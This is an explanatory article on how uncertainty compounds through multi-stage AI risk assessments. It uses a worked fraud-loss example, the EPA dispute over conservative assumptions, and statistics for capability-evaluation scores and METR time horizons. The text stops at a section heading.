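# How Uncertainty Compounds in Multi-Stage AI Risk Assessments

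## What a staged AI risk assessment is and how uncertainty grows along it

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause or enable some harm, and how large that harm would be. Developers of the most capable models carry out these assessments before a release and at intervals afterwards to decide whether to deploy a model, add safeguards or hold it back. They usually can't measure the risk directly, because the harms that worry them most have rarely or never happened, so they work in stages. They test what the model can do, reason about who might exploit those abilities and how, estimate the resulting harm, and compare the estimate with a limit. In a staged assessment, the output of one model, test or judgement is the input of the next.

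Published versions of the sequence are much alike. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its order from general risk-management standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet their legal duties, commit to identifying each risk, testing the model, modelling and estimating the risk, and then deciding whether it is acceptable. Each step involves uncertainty, which becomes part of the input to the next.

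### From a test score to a decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It may be a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, or an uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model's help. Uplift is the increase in an actor's success, speed or reach that comes from using an AI model. The evaluators pass a score to the next stage of the assessment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) relies on benchmarks because uplift studies, though more informative, are expensive and go out of date with the next model. Even a careful score may understate what a model can do, since users can find better prompts and tools than the testers did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

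Assessors then interpret the score using a threat model, which describes who could cause harm with or through an AI system, by what steps and with what result. Threat modellers often work before the test, because they decide what is worth testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how this works at Google DeepMind. The team uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards, and ties that threshold to a measurable score. If the AI model scores below it, the team can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm and needs no mitigations. The team then passes on the result as a label, "not reached".

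Many assessments go straight from this label to a decision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it contains neither a probability nor an amount of harm. The next stage, the third, supplies these, and its result may be a probability, a sum of money or a band. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattack and expresses the result of each as expected annual damage. Where historical data are thin, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) prefers coarse bands, each covering an order of magnitude, to precise probabilities.

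Someone must then compare the result with a capability threshold or a risk threshold (a limit on the probability and size of harm). This comparison can involve judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI runs tests with pass marks set in advance, but its finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold also reflects what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

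A long risk analysis may reach decision-makers as a single sentence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low". METR (2026), an outside evaluator that also saw non-public material, reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. A reader who saw only the words "very low" could not have known this. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for a different risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change in wording alone could mean that the estimated risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

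Different people usually handle each stage. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board normally hears of the decision afterwards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The people who decide are thus several handovers away from the people who watched the model attempt the tasks. Ziosi and colleagues add that evaluations are often hard to reproduce and that developers publish too little detail about them, which makes the results less reliable as inputs to the next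 stage.

### A worked example, and the terms it needs

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model that could help criminals commit one kind of fraud, and that it wants to estimate the annual loss. (The case and its figures are invented.) The test results and the threat model give it four factors, the same four that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks:

annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

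= 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million

The developer's risk threshold is $40 million a year, so on these figures the model passes at half the limit.

All five numbers in that calculation are point estimates, which are single numbers for uncertain quantities with no statement of their spread. Nobody knows that exactly 100 criminals would take up the model. A distribution would be more informative because it gives the range of values a quantity may take and the probability of each. For example, there might be a 5 percent chance of fewer than 33 criminals, a 50 percent chance of more than 100, and a 5 percent chance of more than 300. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, here 33 to 300, is the distribution's 90 percent interval. To obtain such ranges, Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that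 the true value lies between those two. The next step, propagation, is to work out how uncertainty in a calculation's inputs becomes uncertainty in its result. For the developer, that means turning four ranges into one range for the annual loss.

Uncertainty about the number of criminals is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and more evidence, such as a study of criminal forums, could reduce it. Touzet and colleagues think that most uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic. They attribute it to the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access to the models, and a training process that produces systems whose inner logic nobody designed.

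Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when every parameter is known. Even if all four factors were exactly right, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, would not produce exactly 20 successful frauds every year. In about nine years out of ten, the number would fall between 13 and 27. This variation is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimated number of criminals, which could be wrong by a factor of three. The intervals in the rest of the example cover only epistemic uncertainty.

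Model error is the possibility that the structure of a model is wrong, whatever values its parameters take. The fraud formula has no term for AI agents that run frauds without a criminal behind each attempt, and none for banks that tighten their checks after the first losses. A more accurate count of criminals would fix neither omission. Risk modellers sometimes knowingly set this problem aside to keep the work manageable. Murray and colleagues, for example, could have included a "leak" term for routes to harm that nobody had thought of, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Model structures also become outdated. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI has described its original Preparedness Framework, which it largely wrote in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

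### How the spread grows

Each of the four factors now has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The stated value is the median, so the true value is as likely to lie above it as below, and the 90 percent interval runs from one third of the median to three times it. The chance of success, for instance, has a median of 2 percent and an interval from 0.67 to 6 percent. The lognormal shape suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and that people tend to misjudge by a multiple rather than by a fixed amount.

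Using the same factor of 3 throughout makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but real spreads will differ from factor to factor. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one attack scenario, Murray and colleagues found that their answers varied much more for quantities (actors, attempts, damage) than for probabilities, which cannot go above 1. The answers also varied more when the experts had to imagine an AI solving a harder benchmark task.

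Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the annual loss is the sum of the logarithms of the four factors. The usual measure of a bell curve's width is its standard deviation, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the errors are independent, meaning that learning one estimate is too high gives the developer no information about the other three, the variances of the logarithms add. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 1.10 ÷ 1.645, or 0.668, and a variance of 0.446. The four variances add up to 1.78, so the logarithm of the annual loss has a standard deviation of √1.78, or 1.34, which is twice that of a single factor.

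Doubling a width on the logarithmic scale means squaring the factor on the ordinary scale, and 3 squared is 9. The median loss is still $20 million, but its 90 percent interval now runs from $2.2 million (20 ÷ 9) to $180 million (20 × 9). The $40 million threshold lies well inside that range, so a median well below the threshold is no longer enough for a clear pass.

In general, the product of *n* independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of *k*, is uncertain by a factor of *k* to the power of √*n*. Where the spreads differ, the assessor squares the logarithm of each one, adds the squares and takes the square root to get the logarithm of the combined spread. The table applies the rule to the fraud example, treating the remaining factors in each row as exactly known.

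| Uncertain factors | Combined spread, independent errors | 90 percent interval for annual loss | Product of the separate spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $6.7 million to $60 million | 3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | $4.2 million to $95 million | 9 |
| 3 | 6.7 | $3.0 million to $134 million | 27 |
| 4 | 9 | $2.2 million to $180 million | 81 |

If each input is uncertain by a factor of 3, the result is uncertain by more than that. It would be uncertain by only a factor of 3 if three of the inputs added no uncertainty. Independent errors partly cancel, as when the developer overestimates the number of criminals and underestimates their success rate, but not reliably enough to reduce the spread to that of a single input.

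The other wrong answer is 81, which comes from multiplying the four spreads together. That would be right only if all four factors always reached the top of their ranges together. With independent errors, the chance that all four exceed their 95th percentiles is 0.05 to the fourth power, or 1 in 160,000. Even counting every other combination of errors that could produce such a loss, it reaches 81 times its median in only about 1 in 2,000 cases. A developer who multiplied the four upper limits would get $1.62 billion, and presenting that figure as a one-in-twenty bad case would overstate its probability about a hundredfold. The true spread moves from 9 towards 81 when the errors are linked, for instance when one mistaken belief about the model's persuasiveness raises several factors at once.

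Longer chains therefore produce a wider spread, a pattern climate scientists call a "cascade of uncertainty", but the spread grows more slowly than simple multiplication suggests. The table also shows that removing all the uncertainty from a single stage can help only a little. If the developer learned the exact number of criminals and nothing else, the spread would fall from 9 to 6.7.

### Four ways to mishandle it

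The rule assumes that each team passes on its whole range and that the next team uses it once. Assessors depart from this in four ways. They drop uncertainty when they pass on the $20 million, or the label "not reached", without the range behind it. They understate it when they pass on a range that leaves out doubts they know about, such as a range that allows for the small number of test tasks but not for the difference between a test and a real fraud. They count it twice when the evaluators widen their range because the test may have missed some abilities, and the threat modellers then widen theirs for the same reason. They inflate it when each team replaces its best estimate with a cautious limit and the last team treats the product of those limits as an ordinary bad year.

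## What is lost when one stage passes on a single number

When a team passes on an estimate without its range, the next team cannot judge how wrong the estimate could be. The next team can also get a wrong answer, because putting the average input into a calculation does not always produce the average output.

Suppose the level of some substance in the air is equally likely to be 2 or 14, and the substance harms people only above 10. The average is 8, so assessors who receive only that number will predict no harm, yet harm occurs half the time. Assessors can also overestimate the risk. If the level is equally likely to be 8 or 14, the average is 11, and they will predict certain harm when the chance is still one half.

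No such error arises when the output is a straight-line function of the input. If each unit of the substance cost $1 to clean up, a level of 8 would give exactly the average cost. The trouble comes from bends. Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, covers functions that bend upwards, getting steeper as the input rises. For any such function *f*,

average of *f*(x) ≥ *f*(average of x)

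The inequality is reversed for a function that bends downwards. Harm that grows with the excess over 10 bends upwards. Levels of 2 and 14 give excesses of 0 and 4, which average 2, while a steady level of 8, the average of the two levels, gives no excess. Harm that is either present or absent jumps at 10 and then stays flat, so the function bends both ways and the error can have either sign.

Threat models contain many limits of this kind. For example, a bank's fraud team may be able to check a certain number of suspicious payments a day, so that losses climb only above that number. The average number of attempts could be within the team's capacity while plausible high values are far above it. Even someone who cares only about averages therefore needs to know the spread, as *Uncertainty and Variability* (National Academies, 2009) points out. Reducing a test result to "below threshold" loses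 even more information, because it discards the average too.

### From weather to casualties

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL) met this problem when it estimated casualties from toxic gas releases. It used linked models, which it called the hazard chain. Weather models supplied the winds, a dispersion model tracked the gas, and a casualty model turned concentrations into doses and doses into numbers of people harmed. DSTL asked a study group of mathematicians how to carry uncertainty along the chain, and *Propagation of uncertainty through the hazard chain* (Cawthorn, 2012) reported their answer.

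The dispersion model simulated the release many times with random variation in the winds and produced the mean and variance of the gas concentration at each point and moment. DSTL had therefore already done much of the work of estimating the uncertainty. But the casualty model required the actual concentration and could not use a variance. DSTL gave it the mean, which left the extreme concentrations out of the calculation.

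Those extremes matter because of how the casualty model calculates a dose. At each moment it subtracts a threshold from the concentration, counts any negative result as zero, and raises the remainder to a power *n*, the toxic load exponent. It then adds up the results over time:

dose ∝ sum over time of [max(concentration − threshold, 0)]ⁿ

The full formula also includes the person's breathing rate and some reference values. Cawthorn gives an exponent of *n* = 1.3 ± 0.05 for one chemical. An exponent above 1 makes a short exposure to a high concentration worse than a long exposure to a low one. At 1.3, one minute at ten times a given excess over the threshold adds as much to the dose as 20 minutes at that excess.

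The exponent and the threshold both make the function bend upwards, but the threshold can cause a far larger error when only the mean is passed on. With an exponent of 1.3 and no threshold, the earlier levels of 2 and 14 give an average dose only 12 percent higher than a steady level of 8. With a threshold of 10, the steady 8 gives no dose, but the fluctuating gas still gives one. DSTL's method would have predicted no harm from a cloud whose mean concentration stayed just below the threshold, however much the concentration fluctuated.

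In the last step of the chain, DSTL used an S-shaped probit curve to convert a dose into the probability of an effect such as eye irritation, incapacitation or death. The curve steepens at low doses and flattens at high ones, where an assessor who ignores the spread in dose can overstate the casualties. DSTL then drew a random number for each person to decide whether that person became a casualty, although the study group pointed out that multiplying the probability by the population should give the same result statistically. The calculation thus included individual chance, which largely averages out in a big population, but left out the gusts, which affect everyone nearby at once.

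The study group proposed two remedies. One was to draw a possible history of concentrations at random, calculate the dose, and repeat this until the results formed a distribution. This Monte Carlo simulation works with any casualty model because the modeller needs to know only the model's inputs and outputs. It requires a shape for the distribution of concentrations as well as a mean and variance. The group used a bell curve "clipped" at zero, which moves the probability of impossible negative concentrations to a concentration of exactly zero.

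Sampling can require a lot of computation. A typical run might have 10,000 grid points and 500 time steps, so each dose calculation would use about five million linked concentrations, and a good distribution could take tens of thousands of these calculations. To reduce the computation, the group suggested the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which replaces the linked values with a much smaller set of uncorrelated ones that account for most of the variation.

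The other remedy was a semi-analytical method that used the known dose formula. To find the probability that the dose is below a given value, the modeller adds up the probabilities of all the concentration histories that would produce a dose below it. This method suits simple models with few uncertain quantities. Ordinary numerical grids can handle about six, and more efficient grids can handle 10 to 20.

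The group tried sampling on DSTL's example data for a single location, simulating 10,000 doses under two assumptions. One was that the concentration at each moment was independent of the concentration before it, and the other was that concentrations stayed correlated over a timescale of 100, which the group chose arbitrarily for the demonstration. The two distributions of doses differed, because independent highs and lows tend to cancel out over an exposure, while a prolonged high does not. Passing on the mean and variance at every moment would therefore not have been enough, since the casualty modellers also needed to know how long a high concentration was likely to last. The group did not work out how far DSTL's past casualty estimates had been wrong.

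An assessment can leave out the uncertainty from a middle stage and still report a range at the end. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a Monte Carlo simulation for its 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule that accounted only for sampling error in the studies of health effects and of their monetary value. The EPA treated the outputs of its emissions and pollution-transport models as exact. The National Academies committee concluded that the published 95 percent intervals did not reflect the actual level of confidence.

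### A controlled comparison

Physicists have measured the benefit of passing uncertainty from one machine-learning model to the next. In *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions*, Douglas, Mishra and colleagues (2024) studied software for detectors filled with liquid argon. When a neutrino strikes an argon atom, the resulting particles leave trails that often break into fragments. One set of neural networks finds the fragments, and another works out which belong together.

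Douglas and colleagues trained two versions of a network from the later set. Both had the same structure and received the same noisy measurements of each fragment's position, shape and size. The "uncertainty-aware" version also received an estimate of how noisy each measurement was, while the "blind" version received a constant instead. The researchers added artificial noise with a standard deviation between 10 and 30 percent of the true value, and trained 50 networks of each kind.

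The blind networks correctly judged whether two fragments came from the same particle shower 84.6 percent of the time. The aware networks did so 86.4 percent of the time, making about 12 percent fewer errors. The gain was smaller in identifying the fragment that had started a shower, where the blind networks were right 92.3 percent of the time and the aware networks 92.8 percent. In further runs with different amounts of noise, a gap on the first task began to appear at around 5 to 15 percent noise. On the second task, the two versions performed about equally well at every noise level tested.

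The blind networks avoided overconfidence, probably because training had taught them how noisy the measurements usually were. Their stated probabilities matched their error rates about as well as the aware networks' did, but they could not tell a good measurement from a bad one. An AI threat modeller who receives a bare test score has not trained on thousands of past cases with known answers, and so may lose more than these networks did. On the other hand, the aware networks received the exact scale of the noise, which no real evaluation team could supply.

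Direct evidence of this kind is scarce. When Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline*, reviewed earlier work, the neutrino experiment was the only study of uncertainty in chained models that they found in particle physics. Their own chain reconstructs the paths of particles from the marks they leave in a detector. To analyse it, they used the law of total variance, which divides the variance of a stage's output into two parts:

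total variance = variance of the stage's average output as its input varies + average variance of the output when the input is fixed

The stage inherits the first part from the stage before it and adds the second itself. (Péron and colleagues label these the other way round, but the first part vanishes when the input is known exactly, so it must be the inherited one.) Passing on a point estimate effectively sets the inherited part to zero. In the fraud example, threat modellers who take the evaluators' 2 percent as exact lose a quarter of the variance and report a spread of 6.7 instead of 9.

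An error early in a chain does not always damage the final result. Péron and colleagues found that correcting one network's miscalibrated scores did not significantly change how many particle tracks the chain found. They used a loose standard, counting a track as found if the software grouped together at least half of the marks the particle left. A final stage with a sharp cut-off near the estimated value would be much more sensitive to such errors.

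### Which single number?

The fraud formula only multiplies, so it has no threshold that could cause errors. A developer can still underestimate the mean annual loss by passing on only the median of each factor. The medians give a loss of $20 million, but the mean is $49 million.

The difference arises because the distributions are lopsided. The number of criminals can exceed its median of 100 by several hundred but can fall short of it by at most 100. For a lognormal distribution,

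mean = median × e^(variance of the logarithm ÷ 2)

Each factor has a variance of 0.446, so its mean is 1.25 times its median. When errors are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means:

125 × 12.5 × 0.025 × $1.25 million = $49 million

If each team had passed on its mean, the final average would have been right. Each factor's median is a fifth below its mean, so multiplying the four medians understates the expected loss by more than half. The median loss is half the developer's limit of $40 million a year, but the mean loss is above that limit.

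A weakness of the mean is that it depends heavily on the upper tail, where evidence is thinnest. The worst 5 percent of cases contribute 38 percent of the expected loss. There is a 75 percent chance that the true figure is below the mean of $49 million, so the mean is a poor estimate of the probable loss, though it is the right figure to use when weighing expected harm against a cost or a benefit.

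Teams that ask each other for a "best guess" may not notice that they mean different things by it. Some people give the single most likely value, which for these distributions is lower than the median, at about 64 criminals instead of 100. Multiplying four such guesses gives $3.4 million. The same beliefs about the four factors can therefore produce an estimate of $3.4 million, $20 million or $49 million, depending on which summary each team chose.

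### A cautious value at every stage

Many assessors know that a middle value can understate a risk, so they pass on a high value instead. In the fraud example, multiplying four 95th percentiles gives $1.62 billion, and there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the true loss is higher.

Risk analysts call this compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety". *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) showed that multiplying the same upper percentile of several independent inputs always gives a higher percentile of the result. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compared two ways to measure the effect. The first divides the calculated value by the result's true value at the intended percentile. The true 95th percentile of the fraud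 loss is $180 million, so the ratio is 9. The second finds the percentile where the calculated value actually falls, which here is about the 99.95th.

Cullen applied these measures to simple products and five published simulations, and found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others. Compounding is severe in the fraud example because its four factors are equally uncertain. If one were instead uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three by a factor of only 1.2, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give about the 98th percentile of the result, which is less than twice the true 95th.

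A team can correct for the problem by passing on a less extreme value only if it knows how many other teams there are and how uncertain their factors are. In the fraud example, four values at about the 79th percentile multiply to the correct $180 million, but with nine equally uncertain factors the right choice would be the 71st percentile. If each team instead passes on its whole distribution, a later team can combine the stages by simulation and read off whichever percentile the decision requires.

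### The American dispute over cautious assumptions

The longest argument about this practice concerns the EPA's estimates of cancer risk. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) found that the agency's assumptions tended to raise the estimate at every stage. When the EPA estimated emissions, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. When it estimated exposure, it calculated the risk to someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To convert exposure into risk, it used the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. Any of these choices might look prudent alone, but if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

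Nichols and Zeckhauser's deeper objection was that caution distorts comparisons between risks, because assessors exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may ban the safer chemical. Something similar nearly happened when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Critics warned that less lead would mean more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than a thousand times higher. For lead, it had counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near existing levels of exposure, and it had left women out of its estimate for adults.

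An AI developer that used cautious values to rank threats would face the same distortion. If the factors were as uncertain as those in the fraud example, a threat model with four factors would overstate the 95th percentile ninefold, and one with nine factors would overstate it 729-fold. The ranking would depend largely on how many steps the modellers had used to describe each threat.

Viscusi et al. (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, later measured the effect at 141 hazardous waste sites in the Superfund programme, under which the EPA oversees clean-ups. They recalculated the risks using mean values for contaminant concentrations, length of exposure and the amount that people swallow. The EPA's cautious values gave risks 27 times as high. With the means, clean-up would have become optional at over 40 percent of the sites that required it. The difference came from only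 three parameters, which contributed a factor of three each on average, and the recalculation kept the EPA's other cautious assumptions.

Some of the caution came from the assumed scenario rather than from any parameter. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) reports that EPA analysts assumed people would build homes on sites where they might one day do so, without considering how likely this was. The article opens with Stephen Breyer's account of a dump in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Spending another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

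The critics also accused the EPA of missing its own target, which was that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the exposed population should face a risk above its goal after a clean-up. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the agency's guidance compounded cautious assumptions and so demanded far more protection than that. On this view, officials had made a policy choice in setting the target, and the technical guidance had quietly replaced it with another.

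The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), which one member of a divided committee wrote for the defenders of caution, gives their mathematical reply. When a quantity is very uncertain, a few extreme possibilities pull its mean far above its median, so a value that looks cautious may be no higher than the mean. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 25, the mean and the 95th percentile are almost the same, and multiplying many such percentiles would not exaggerate the expected risk. By the same reasoning, "best estimates" that are medians or most likely values are "anti-conservative", as the $20 million in the fraud example is.

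The argument is correct, but it applies only when uncertainty is enormous. A factor of 25 for one standard deviation means that the 90 percent interval runs from about 1/200 of the median to 200 times the median. In the fraud example, each factor's 95th percentile is only 3 times its median and 2.4 times its mean. Multiplying four such percentiles gives 33 times the expected loss, almost the same exaggeration as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example. The argument may hold for the step from animal tests to human cancer, where rival models can give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It can't refute the Superfund result, because Viscusi et al. compared the cautious estimates with estimates based on means, not medians.

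The defenders also argued from the purpose of the estimates. Someone with a plane to catch allows for a long queue at the airport, because arriving ten minutes late is worse than arriving ten minutes early. The appendix applies the same reasoning to public health and cites the Clean Air Act, which required an "ample margin of safety". This is a good reason to be cautious somewhere in the process, but it does not require a separate margin at every stage. A traveller who adds half an hour each for traffic, the queue and security will usually arrive much earlier than necessary.

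The whole committee accepted one use for cautious chains, which is screening. If an estimate stays below the limit even when every assumption is pessimistic, the assessors can set that risk aside. But a pessimistic estimate above the limit, such as $1.62 billion against a limit of $40 million, shows only that the developer needs a better analysis.

The dispute continued in 1995, when members of Congress introduced bills that would have made agencies use central estimates of exposure. *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (EPA staff, 2004) summarised public comments on the agency's methods. Most of the comments followed the chemical industry's complaint that cautious assumptions could overstate risks by "several orders of magnitude". Others complained that the EPA understated the risk to people exposed to many chemicals at once, because it assessed chemicals one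 at a time. Both complaints could be right, since using pessimistic values for every factor in a formula does not compensate for a missing factor. In May 2025 the White House's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* called for federal science to be "communicative of error and uncertainty". According to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era*, the order also told agencies to rely on highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions only where the law required them or they were otherwise pertinent.

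The two sides were fairly close on uncertain parameters. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report a range of estimates and the probability of each. The National Academies appendix also recommended reporting distributions, so that the official in charge could choose a level of caution openly. They disagreed about what to do when scientists have two rival models. Suppose one model estimates a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another estimates 1 in 10,000, and scientists give the first a 90 percent chance of being right. Nichols and Zeckhauser would take the weighted average, about 2 in 100,000. The appendix recommended using the higher figure as long as knowledgeable scientists considered its model plausible, and keeping it until a general consensus formed against that model.

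## Stating the uncertainty of a capability evaluation

The first number that one team passes to another in an AI risk assessment is usually a test score. Suppose a developer decides to add stronger safeguards if a model can solve at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. It then gives the model 40 of these tasks, and the model solves 16, or 40 percent. Reporting only that the threshold was "not reached" would leave out the uncertainty in this score. The 40 tasks are a sample of those the evaluators could have set, and another sample would probably have produced a different score.

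### Sampling error

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of tasks to the next. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* unrelated tasks,

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a model that solves 16 of 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40) = 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. Evaluators usually report a 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. Here the interval is about 25 to 55 percent, which includes the threshold. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks. If the model had solved 64 of 160, the interval would be 32 to 48 percent, entirely below the threshold.

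To calculate the probability that the model is over the threshold, the evaluators also need a prior, which describes what they believed before the test. A uniform prior treats every true success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With that prior, the probability that the true rate is 50 percent or more equals the probability of getting 16 or fewer heads in 41 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 10 percent. Evaluators who had just seen a slightly weaker model score 45 percent on similar tasks should choose a different prior and would get a higher probability.

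Reporting only "not reached" treats that 10 percent chance as zero, and the error grows with the number of domains. Suppose the developer tests five independent abilities and the model scores 16 out of 40 on each. The evaluators would report "not reached" five times, but the chance that the model has crossed at least one of the five thresholds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Benchmarks often contain groups of tasks about the same program or document, and a model that solves one task in a group is more likely to solve the rest. If each group has *m* tasks and the correlation within a group is *r*,

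corrected standard error = standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the 40 hacking tasks were 10 groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would give only as much information as 16 independent tasks, and the standard error would be 1.58 times as large. The interval would widen to between 16 and 64 percent, and the chance that the model is over the threshold would rise to about one in five.

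Repeated attempts at the same task are an extreme case of related questions. METR runs each task six times when measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the hacking tasks followed roughly that pattern, six attempts at each of the 40 would give about as much information as one attempt at each of 55 unrelated tasks, not 240. An evaluator who entered 240 in the formula would report an interval of 34 to 46 percent and wrongly rule out the threshold.

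Small samples are especially uninformative about rare successes. A model that can solve 2 percent of hacking tasks has a 45 percent chance of solving none of the 40. As a rule of thumb, when a model fails all *n* tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which is 7.5 percent for 40 tasks and 1 percent for 300. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures. METR (2026) estimated that finding out which tasks models can complete 99 percent of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1 percent, because if 2 percent were broken, every model would look less than 99 percent reliable.

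### Estimating success on a long task

Evaluators can rarely run hundreds of attempts at a long task, such as a complete cyberattack. Phuong et al. proposed the milestone method for such tasks. Evaluators divide the task into parts and measure how often the agent completes each one, giving it a correct solution to the previous part if it failed there. They then multiply these success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. If an agent completes each of five parts 40 percent of the time, the estimate is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. At that rate, 100 attempts at the whole task would have a 36 percent chance of producing no successes, while 20 attempts at each part would give a much steadier estimate.

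*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) confirmed that the milestone method reduces the variance of the estimate, but found that it underestimates the true success rate on many real-world tasks, which the paper attributed to the method's constraining assumptions. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the agent must pass through every milestone and if its chances at one part do not depend on how it handled the others. An agent that finds a shortcut breaks the first condition. The second fails if, for example, half of the agent's attempts begin with a good plan, which gives it a 70 percent chance at each part, and half begin with a bad plan, which gives it 10 percent. The average for each part is 40 percent, so the milestone estimate for a five-part task is 1 percent, but the agent completes the whole task about 8 percent of the time.

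Phuong et al. also proposed "expert best-of-N", which uses an agent's performance under human guidance to estimate how it would do alone. The 2024 study found that this method underestimated success even more severely, and on every task, because of a flaw in how it adjusts for the human's help. Both methods can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. The study recommended drawing on the literature on Monte Carlo estimation instead.

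Since March 2025 METR has used another approach to long tasks, which is to test a model on many tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert takes, and fit an S-shaped curve relating length to the chance of success. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's "50 percent time horizon". This avoids dividing up tasks, but the result depends on the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily at other lengths. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

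The human times are uncertain too, but METR's calculation treats them as exact, so a point estimate passes from one step to the next within a single evaluation. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty forward in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14 percent, because random errors in the times of individual tasks largely cancel out over a whole set. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would not cancel out, and would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The estimated time in which horizons double was much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set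 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Errors that more tasks do not cure

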